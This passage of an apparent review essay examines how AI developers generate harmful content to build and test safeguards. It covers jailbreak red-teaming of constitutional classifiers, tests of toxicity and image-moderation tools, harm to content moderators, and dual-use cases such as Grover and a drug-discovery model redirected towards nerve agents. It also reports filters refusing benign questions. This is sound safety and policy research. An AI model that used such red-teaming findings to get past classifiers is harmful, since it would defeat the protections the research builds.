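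Sharma and colleagues then wrote many more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and trained new classifiers for chemical weapons. These classifiers cut the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86% to below 5%, even though the test used kinds of attack that were left out of the training data. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, so it affects students and chemists more. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing.

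Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which has a different design but trains on the same kind of generated data. It uses a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the activations the chatbot produces anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. The probe checks everything and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which considers the question and the answer together. For that 5.5%, the final score is

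0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the new system with Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old system and with two intermediate designs. An attack counts as a serious success if it got fairly detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (old system = 100) | Serious successes per 1,000 attempts | Share of queries refused |
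|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and easy to measure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

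The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the old system, which would make the drop about a third. The new system also refuses slightly more queries than either intermediate design. These figures count all refused queries, including any that the system was right to refuse.

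The security figure depends on one serious success in about 198,000 attempts, which testers made over about 1,736 hours on the new system. A second success would have doubled the rate and made it worse than that of either intermediate design. No tester found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would. The paid testers hadn't found such a method for the earlier design with two classifiers in sequence either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to break a system is therefore weak evidence that nobody can.

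### Testing detectors with generated posts

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* uses generated abuse only for testing. The researchers had language models reply to real Reddit threads as simulated users, each with a biography, interests and a strategy for being unpleasant, such as trying to shock people. Five people then judged 100 comments, half meant to be harmful and half harmless, and the majority verdict matched the intention 96% of the time.

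Detectors did much worse. Four systems, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, caught an average of 31.1% of the generated abuse, even with a low threshold for flagging. They averaged 63.2% on CADD, an existing collection of abusive posts from which the researchers had borrowed their categories. On generated trolling they averaged 13.5%, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% on two older collections.

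These results show that the detectors miss comments that people recognise as harmful, but not how often they would miss real abuse. The models that wrote the comments were trained to avoid harmful output, and the researchers concede that this may have kept the comments from being openly aggressive. Real abuse often is openly aggressive, and detectors are better at catching it. The detection test also couldn't measure false alarms, because all the comments in it were meant to be harmful.

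### Testing image models and moderation tools

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how readily image generators make harmful pictures and how well moderation tools catch them. They gave prompts based on news captions to five freely downloadable models with no separate safety filter. At least four people rated each of 1,500 pictures.

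Prompts for gore produced violent pictures 89.2% of the time. The rates were lower for sexual content (47.6%), hate speech (46.0%), stereotypes (43.6%) and self-harm (34.5%). These figures include mild cases. With the original captions, over 96% of pictures were safe in every category. The pictures are often unconvincing, but raters judged 30.9% of the harmful ones from FLUX.1-dev, the most realistic of the five models, to be clearly realistic.

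The researchers then ran three moderation tools on the same pictures. The table gives the share of harmful pictures that each one caught.

| Harm | OpenAI Moderation | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

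OpenAI's tool misses most sexual and self-harm pictures, but when it flags one, it is right more than 90% of the time. ShieldGemma and Rekognition catch more of the self-harm pictures, but fewer than a fifth of the pictures they flag for self-harm show it.

The results in the bottom two rows are less damning than they look, because OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no specific categories for hateful or stereotyped pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore counted any flag, whatever the reason. Still, a platform that relies on these tools has little protection against such pictures. The raters also agreed less about hate and stereotypes than about violence or sex, and since all eight were Greek, people elsewhere might have judged the pictures differently.

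This study makes a fairly good case for generating harmful images to test defences. The researchers found specific gaps in tools that platforms use, and needed people to rate only 1,500 pictures. They also withheld the dataset and the software that made it, which reduces the risk of helping attackers. The method can't be used for every harm, because making a sexual image of a child can be a crime even when it's done to test a filter.

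### Do the gains carry over to real abuse?

ToxiGen's gains shrank a great deal on text that people had written. Anthropic's classifiers, which were trained largely on machine-written examples, have done better against human-written attacks, at least those from paid testers. Sharma and colleagues found that about 14% of a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, compared with 0.5% once the model had both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts they had never used for training, and about 1.4% of attacks got through.

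Paid testers differ from people who want to build a weapon, and their questions differ from those of ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers, which implies that the generated examples still differ from that traffic.

False alarms in practice suggest the same. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added strict filters for hacking, biology and chemistry that pass flagged conversations to a weaker model. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the company expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, but users soon complained of many false alarms, and an immunologist reported that standard cancer terminology had set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered them, though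 the same question got a normal answer shortly afterwards. These are anecdotes, and they concern a broader set of filters than the one that refused 0.05% of queries. But a list of near misses is unlikely to include every innocent question, and a developer may only find the gaps after release.

Real traffic also contains misuse that developers didn't think to generate. Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each answer, whether the conversation looks harmful. Since June 2026, the system has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed and has helped improve its other classifiers. Such monitoring complements generated data by finding new harms that developers can then add to their rules.

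Monitoring also has limits. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, but the stronger classifier also makes mistakes. The false-alarm rate was 1%, which would mean about 10,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations. That is tolerable because the system only marks conversations for later investigation and doesn't block anything, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Monitoring also finds a harm only after someone has attempted it, so it is poorly suited to learning about weapons.

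Generating more or better harmful examples can improve a classifier, but this doesn't help where the classifier isn't running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's classifiers for biological weapons were missing from a large number of exchanges with contractors.

### Do generated examples repeat stereotypes?

A hate speech dataset has to contain stereotypes, because people who write hate speech use them. But a model that generates the examples may keep repeating the same few stereotypes, and detectors trained on those examples may miss others.

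*Beyond Static Benchmarks* reports that simple prompting tends to produce stereotyped and repetitive abuse. Giving the models invented users to imitate reduced the repetition. The vocabulary of the trolling comments from Llama-3.1 70B grew from 4,044 words to 6,776, and GPT-4o's grew from 4,707 to 6,902. But a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a wider range of prejudices. In two comments printed in the paper, different simulated users respond to Korean pop stars' usernames, one by sneering at plastic surgery and the other by bringing up North Korean hackers.

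ToxiGen has a related fault. GPT-3 sometimes generated text about a different group from the one in its examples, and Hartvigsen and colleagues suspect that it confused some identities. A detector trained on such text might learn less about the specific abuse that each group receives. But ToxiGen contains equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, which should weaken the association between mentioning a minority and being toxic. Generated data can therefore repeat stereotypes about a group and still make detectors less likely to flag harmless statements about that group.

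Neither team measured whether the stereotypes made detectors worse. Measuring this would require testing a detector trained on generated text on human-written abuse aimed at each group, preferably written or chosen by the group's members. The test would show whether the detector misses the kinds of abuse that the model never wrote.

### Would collected or expert-written examples do as well?

Collected datasets might be enough to train detectors of ordinary hate speech, since the generated passages in PersonaHate barely helped a detector that had already learned from such datasets. ToxiGen improved existing detectors more clearly. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested those detectors on text written by people, but didn't compare ToxiGen with an equal amount of new human-written text. People can also produce hard cases in large numbers, as DynaHate, in which people wrote posts to find detectors'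 weaknesses, has 41,134 entries. However, someone has to spend their working day writing or reading abuse, which can be distressing.

A few well-chosen examples can help a lot. O'Neill and colleagues raised their judge's accuracy from 44% to 80% before generating any prompts, by training it on just 150 prompts that people had selected, half of them harmful and half contentious but acceptable. More training on those 150 stopped helping, so the generated prompts did add something, although the test contained only 100 prompts.

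There is better evidence on a different task, recognising AI-made pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that detectors trained only on everyday scenes gave AI-made pictures a lower probability of being AI-made as the pictures became more explicit. One detector, SPAI, gave safe pictures an average of 87.6% and the most extreme ones 79.9%. A version also trained on AI-made pictures from social media, some of them explicit, gave the most extreme ones 97.3%. Other people had already made and posted those pictures, so the developers didn't have to generate any explicit ones. The extra pictures differed from the original training data in more than explicitness, however. The test also contained no real photographs, so the improved detector might be more likely to call a real explicit photograph fake.

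Generated data is easier to justify for weapons, where real examples are scarce and a single miss could do great harm. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with simply instructing Claude to judge whether a conversation was harmful. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. This supports training on generated examples over not training at all, but it doesn't show whether a smaller set written by weapons experts would have been enough. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the generated dataset, so developers may sometimes generate more than they need.

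Some failures can be fixed without new examples. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures, but its scores usually ranked them above other pictures (AUC 0.95). A platform could catch many more of them by lowering the threshold, though it would also get some more false alarms. For stereotypes, all three tools ranked pictures no better than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't help and developers would need new training data.

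## Harm to the people who read, label and appear in the material

Somebody usually has to look at harmful material before a developer can train a detector on it. Most research on how this affects people concerns content moderators, who review posts for social media companies and remove those that break the rules. Data labellers do similar work for AI developers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers also have to get a model to produce a harmful answer, record it and start again.

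Kirk and colleagues also count readers and reviewers of the research, and the people the material demeans, among those at risk. Researchers can also suffer for what they publish. After a 2021 paper on online misogyny appeared, people abused the researchers online, published their private details and complained to their funders, and politicians publicly attacked them.

### Injury among content moderators

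The most serious findings come from Nairobi, where former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and Sama, the contractor that employed them. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81% of those assessed as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks and nightmares. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, many had stopped moderating about a year before he examined them, so their symptoms were lasting. He concluded that the work was the main cause of their PTSD.

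A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence of illness than a questionnaire. But Kanyanya made these diagnoses for a lawsuit, and the reports mention no comparison group, such as people in Nairobi who had lost other stressful jobs. The high rate can't be explained only by who volunteered to be assessed. About 117 people had severe PTSD, which would be 63% of all 185 claimants even if none of the 41 who didn't volunteer had it. The figures are much weaker evidence about moderators who didn't sue. Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the case, claims that the work gives lifelong PTSD to almost everyone who does it, which goes well beyond this evidence.

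Surveys find that distress is common but usually milder. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a questionnaire about the previous week, 24.4% reported moderate to severe distress, and a third scored at a level associated with clinical depression. The survey had no comparison group, and Spence and DeMarco instead cite a study of students, 17.2% of whom scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and one of the general population, whose average score was 4.7 out of 40. The moderators averaged 10.7. Neither group is a close match for the moderators, who were mostly men and mostly in Asia. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said that their wellbeing had improved, which is evidence against the idea that moderation harms everyone.

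Finding out whether moderators' mental health gets worse over time requires measuring it more than once. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, all of whom had access to its resilience training. They measured secondary traumatic stress, which comes from witnessing other people's trauma, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average was 21.1 in the first three months of the job, 21.5 after 5 to 10 months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose slightly.

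These results are reassuring, but TaskUs employs the researchers, and only 131 moderators completed the third survey. The published averages imply that the 180 moderators who did not complete it averaged about 22.3 for traumatic stress on the second survey, compared with 20.4 for those who did. Some of them may have joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because the work was hurting them. The company also screens applicants for psychological resilience, so its moderators may cope better than most.

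The two kinds of evidence don't really conflict. Moderators who sue over an injury are likely to be among the worst affected, and a survey of current staff misses people who have already left, so neither gives a reliable rate of PTSD among moderators in general. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a clinical case report, describes PTSD in a moderator seen in Barcelona. This supports the view that moderators can develop PTSD from the work, but a single case can't show how common it is.

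Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish court that found a moderator's mental illness to be work-related. The Kenyan courts have mostly ruled on procedure. In 2024, the Court of Appeal let the claims against Meta go ahead (TRT World, *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*). allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* describes a 2026 ruling in the moderators' favour, but the only order it mentions is for a Meta director to answer questions about her affidavit. The case was back in court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

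### Labelling text for AI developers

Sama also supplied workers who were paid less than $2 an hour to label toxic text for OpenAI, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, drawing on that investigation, reports that about 36 people did the work and that Sama expected each of them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. All four workers quoted in the investigation said the work had left them "mentally scarred". Richard Mathenge, one of the labellers, told TIME that he and his colleagues were "dealing with serious trauma" after months of classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse. Sama says its workers could see therapists individually and in groups.

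These accounts suggest that text alone can injure people, but they don't show how often it does. We also can't apply the Nairobi diagnoses directly to labellers. The labellers had two to four minutes for each passage. The moderators reviewed videos and pictures as well as text and had 70 seconds for each item, later cut to 50, according to court records described in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026).

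Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but continued to label AI data, then announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi when Meta ended a major contract (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). In November 2026, the human rights group The Oversight Lab called for compensation for affected data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

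### Which safeguards work?

Kirk and colleagues recommend that a team working with harmful text first hold a briefing to discuss what it will encounter and why. They also recommend that at least one member have done such work before and that nobody work alone. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence on how much they help. TaskUs discusses the job with all applicants before hiring them, so its results can't isolate the effect of a briefing.

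**Limits on exposure** have more support. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The two less-exposed groups scored about the same, so spreading the work among more people might help even if everyone still does some. However, the survey asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing, which would produce the same pattern.

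Teams can reduce exposure by labelling only the examples a model would learn most from. Spence and DeMarco also recommend rotating moderators between types of content and requiring breaks. What people do in the breaks may matter. Savio and colleagues describe a study in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced moderators reported more stress afterwards.

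**Check-ins** let people say how the work is affecting them, and Kirk and colleagues want teams to offer an anonymous channel as well. The evidence is indirect. About 31% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had some concern about the confidentiality of their company's wellbeing service, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. Odongo reports that many moderators in Kenya had signed agreements that left them unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

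The results for **psychological support** are mixed. Moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress and wellbeing were not significantly better. The comparison may understate the benefit, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. In Savio and colleagues' study, moderators' stress scores stayed flat, which is consistent with resilience training working, but there was no untrained group for comparison. The researchers argue that withholding the training from some moderators would be unethical, and suggest comparing two programmes or different amounts of the same one instead.

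Offering support also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Sama says it gave its moderators unlimited mental health support, while the moderators say they didn't have enough access to counsellors.

**Blurring and greyscale** probably have the best experimental support. Savio and colleagues summarise three studies in which blurring or filtering pictures reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. This does not yet show that blurring or filtering prevents PTSD. Meta says its moderators can choose to see graphic content blurred or in black and white, but a moderator with 50 seconds to find a violation may need to see it clearly. The method is also harder to use on text, because masking the abusive words can hide what the labeller has to judge.

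**Dummy data** is harmless text that programmers use while they write and test their code. They load the real data only when they need to train the model. This clearly reduces how much abuse the programmers see, but it doesn't reduce how much the labellers see.

### Content warnings and HarmCheck

A content warning lets readers decide whether to continue, and it might make the material less upsetting for those who do. These effects need separate tests because a warning could have the first without the second. Researchers could show a warning to a random half of their readers, count how many readers stop, and measure distress before and after those who continue see the material. Measuring it beforehand matters because the warning itself might make people anxious.

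Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that warnings can "risk reinforcing harm", citing a 2021 study of how warnings affect people's reactions to negative memories. They think the benefits of telling readers what to expect probably outweigh this risk, but they don't measure those benefits. They recommend a clear warning at least a page before the first example. The case for this rests mainly on letting people choose whether to read on, so it is weaker for a labeller, who has to read the next passage to get paid, than for a reader who can put the paper down. Reviewers are in between, since they can decline a paper but can't properly assess one without reading its examples.

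Kirk and colleagues propose HarmCheck, a documentation standard for research on harmful text. Researchers write a short statement under each of five headings. They describe the risks and how they protected the people doing the work, list the content warnings, explain how they separated the abusive examples from their own words, correct any false claims they quote, and say how they protected the dignity and privacy of the people in the data. The heading on false claims is optional and mainly concerns misinformation.

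Kirk and colleagues filled in the HarmCheck form for three kinds of harmful text. This shows that researchers can use the form, but they didn't test whether it reduces harm. A team could complete it well and still give its labellers too much to read. More realistically, the form lets outsiders see which precautions a team took. If many teams reported their safeguards and also measured distress in the same way, researchers could start to learn which safeguards work.

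### Letting machines do the labelling

Having a language model label the data could protect people far more than any of these safeguards. For *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) collected 1,920 machine-written conversations in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant of a different race or caste. One researcher studied 50 of them to design a rating scale, and three experts then labelled 100, about 5% of the collection, for seven kinds of harm, such as questioning a group's competence. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the full collection.

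GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy ranged from 76% to 93% across the seven kinds of harm. Dammu and colleagues chose the best of 31 prompts using the same 100 conversations on which they measured this accuracy, so the model may do slightly worse on new ones. Human labels are also imperfect, since all three experts chose the same point on the four-point scale only 63.3% of the time. For data where a few wrong labels do little damage, using the model to replace most of the human reading seems worthwhile.

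The trade is worse when the model's errors fall on particular groups. Dammu and colleagues found that two older automatic tools, Perspective API and Detoxify, often missed prejudice in polite language. If a developer used such tools to label training data, a new detector would learn to miss the same prejudice. It could also learn to treat harmless mentions of minorities as abuse, an error that earlier audits found in filters. People checking a random sample might not notice either problem, because a small sample may contain few examples about any one group.

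Developers can check more examples from the groups where they expect errors, but this again exposes people to some of the harmful material and may concentrate that exposure on fewer of them. Dammu and colleagues relied on annotators with experience of the Indian caste system and of race in the United States, who could recognise insults that others might miss. The people best able to check the labels may therefore be those whom the material hurts most, so how to share the work fairly is a moral question as well as a practical one.

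Automation helps moderators less than it helps researchers. A researcher can accept some wrong labels in a large dataset, but a platform may have to judge a particular post correctly. Spence and DeMarco point out that people still have to review what the software flags. If the software handles the easy cases and filters out the harmless posts, each remaining moderator may see fewer items but a higher proportion of disturbing ones.

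### Quoting abuse in a paper

Even if a machine does all the labelling, researchers have to decide how much of the material to print. Quoting an insult gives it new readers, some of whom belong to the group it targets. Kirk and colleagues also cite research in which seeing false headlines made people more likely to accept them, even when they knew the headlines were false. They warn that printing stereotypes without context can strengthen them in a similar way. Some groups appear in datasets mostly as targets of abuse, and a paper that quotes only the abuse presents them the same way.

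Quoting an abusive post can also expose the person who appears in it. Removing their name may not protect them if a reader can find the original by searching for its exact words. The harm is much more serious for people shown in sexual abuse imagery, because republishing the material repeats the abuse.

The argument for printing harmful examples is that readers cannot judge a study without them. A paper may report that a detector missed half of the hate speech in a test, but readers need to see some of the missed posts to decide whether they were hateful. Kirk and colleagues accept this argument. They imagine a reviewer who complains that the quotations in a hate speech paper are upsetting despite a warning. They answer that authors sometimes need examples to show what they studied and how severe it was, but ask authors to justify each example and print no more than necessary.

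How much an author can hide depends on the kind of abuse. In an openly hateful sentence, placeholders such as "[IDENTITY]" and "[SLUR]" preserve the structure and most of what a reader needs. They work less well for the prejudice that Dammu and colleagues studied. In one of their examples, a speaker worries that a Black applicant might have trouble communicating with a mostly White team. The sentence has no slur to replace, and removing the races would remove the evidence of prejudice. Dammu and colleagues print such sentences in full, after a warning on the first page. Models wrote the conversations and the applicants are invented, so the quotations don't expose any real applicant, but they still repeat stereotypes about real groups.

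Authors who quote real people can paraphrase their posts, remove usernames and cite only the platform and month. This is easy to get wrong. Kirk and colleagues recommend removing identifying details, but their example of abusive game chat shows several players' screen names.

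## When research on harmful content helps attackers

A dataset that identifies nobody can still help someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers call knowledge or tools dual use when they serve both protection and attack. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of nitroglycerine. The doctor who first made it studied it for lowering blood pressure, but it also led to dynamite. AI models for biology raise the same problem. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus bind more tightly to the cells it infects.

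### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes a hateful lie about a minority but includes a working method for producing thousands of convincing hateful lies.

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. Showing that something is possible can be enough, because others then know that the effort could succeed. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public. This can help an attacker work out which of the many ways to do harm are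 worth trying.

Attention hazards weaken the common defence that published material was already available. Suppose a paper ranks twenty known ways around a chatbot's refusals by how often they work. Even if all twenty are already on the web, the ranking saves an attacker most of the search.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, as when Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that then became a bestseller. He also cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets gives people status and power, which is a reason to be sceptical when they insist on secrecy. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and he thinks the best response is often to ignore them. His categories help a researcher notice what a publication might reveal, but they aren't enough to decide whether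 to publish it.

### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain. The paper responds to a dispute over GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the weights of its larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker and then publish it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, released his team's model in full and argued that researchers needed such tools to guard against misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

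Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the security arguments also apply to AI. Their answer depends partly on what each side already knows. Publishing a discovery does little for attackers who would have made it themselves or heard it from one another, or for defenders who already know about the danger. On platforms such as Facebook, the defender is a large company with many AI researchers, and it may be the party most likely to make the discovery unaided. Publishing could then help attackers more because they had more to learn.

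Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Someone with no training can't do much with a research paper, and someone as skilled as its authors doesn't need it. People between these levels gain the most, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in that range depends on what a team releases. A new scientific idea mainly helps skilled people who hadn't thought of it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. A team that publishes its findings without the weights can inform other experts while giving little help to an attacker with a small budget.

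Defenders then need to find a solution and deploy it before attackers do much damage. A solution can spread quickly if one company can apply it centrally, but it may never spread if it requires millions of people to change their habits.

Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a conference or a company writing its rules, but it is less convincing for a single team whose rival is about to publish, since waiting may prevent no harm.

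### Why software flaws favour disclosure

For most software flaws, publishing after a short delay tends to help defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding flaws is easier than making scientific discoveries.

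Other flaws are harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some dangers have no fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but would not have helped people survive a nuclear attack.

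Many AI misuses resemble the master key more than the software flaw, because they exploit how people ordinarily behave. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that. Software might be able to detect a generated voice, but using it would require monitoring telephone calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

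Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of AI research, publishing helps misuse more than it helps prevent it, and that this happens more often in AI than in computer security. They reached this conclusion by comparing fields, not by counting cases of misuse. They also left out benefits of openness such as faster science and public scrutiny of laboratories, so publishing could still be worthwhile even when it helps misuse more than it helps prevent it.

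Some kinds of harmful content are easier to defend against than others. A new trick for getting a company's chatbot to describe a weapon is much like a software flaw. The company can add the trick to its classifier's training data and protect the whole service at once, so researchers can reasonably tell the company first and publish later. A trick that works on an open-weight model is harder to deal with, because people can keep using old copies. A tool for writing personalised racist messages is harder still, because every platform has to detect the messages itself, and any that get through do harm as soon as someone reads them.

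### Grover: fake news to detect fake news

In 2019, a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, because they thought imitating a malicious user would help people understand the threat and build tools against it. They published the code for building the model and its dataset with the research. At first, researchers had to email them for the larger versions' weights, but the team released these to everyone several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Rowan Zellers, one of the makers, and recognised his reasons from computer security: malicious people could easily build their own model, knowing about an attack helps with defence, and secrecy doesn't work.

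The team also used what Grover had learned to detect generated articles, but found that the detector could help an attacker too. When they ran Grover's articles through it and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector could still catch them if it was first trained on many of them, so defenders need new examples whenever attackers adapt. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make the detector freely available, even though it is the defensive half of the project.

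Detecting that Grover wrote an article also doesn't show whether the article is false. Many people now use models to write things that are true, so a platform that deleted everything a detector flagged would remove some harmless text. It would also leave up propaganda that people wrote without a model.

The project also shows how quickly researchers can overcome a limitation that made an earlier model seem safe. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda. Grover, released later that year, could write an article to fit a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to consider what later models in the same line of work might do, as well as the current model's weaknesses.

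### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a model for designing drug molecules that rewarded them for their predicted effect on a disease and penalised them for predicted toxicity. In 2021, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about misuse. To prepare, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had the model reward toxicity instead.

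In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity. None of these nerve agents were in the training data, which adds to the evidence that leaving something out of training doesn't always stop a model from generating it.

The team published a short account in 2022 but withheld the details of the method from everyone except the journal's reviewers. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that organized the conference, approved the paper before submission. The team had already removed some details, and the editor and reviewers then removed more.

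The paper probably gave attackers little practical help. The experiment established less than the headline number suggests, because nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, not that its new molecules are toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original paper, treat it as a wake-up call but say it would be easier to use traditional agents than to develop something new, because ways of making the traditional ones are known and partly published.

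Withholding the details may not have achieved much either. The paper's main hazard was the idea that a model used to avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them, and that idea was in the abstract. The company had built its model on software similar to freely available programs, so a skilled chemist could probably have reconstructed the rest. The details would have helped less skilled people most, but they would still have had to make the molecule.

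The work made defenders more aware of possible misuse. The team had spent decades using computers to improve health and say that misuse had never occurred to them, so other companies may have missed it too. Brackmann and colleagues have seen the same thing at the conference, where scientists' intentions are often less of a problem than their ignorance of how others could use their work. Ekins says the White House, the FBI and the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons were among those who got in touch after publication. He still asks whether the team should have done the work at all. The value of this awareness depends on whether companies go on to restrict their tools. Ekins and his co-authors have recommended waiting lists for access, and letting outsiders use a model through an online service without downloading it.

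### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on more than three million discussion threads from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used bots to post the model's output on the board, and he put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Li, Chen and colleagues, who later used posts from the same board to study steering, did neither. People downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,000 times before Hugging Face cut off access, Fortune (2022) reported.

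Most of the criticism concerned these two acts rather than the training. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with making and testing the model. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, her main concern was that anyone could use it, and she also objected to the tens of thousands of harmful posts the bot made. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said his company would probably have tried to discourage it.

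On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning Kilcher's deployment of GPT-4chan, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it, according to The Gradient (2022). The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had posted hateful comments without revealing that a bot had written them. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed the unrestricted deployment, but he thought that publicly condemning one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

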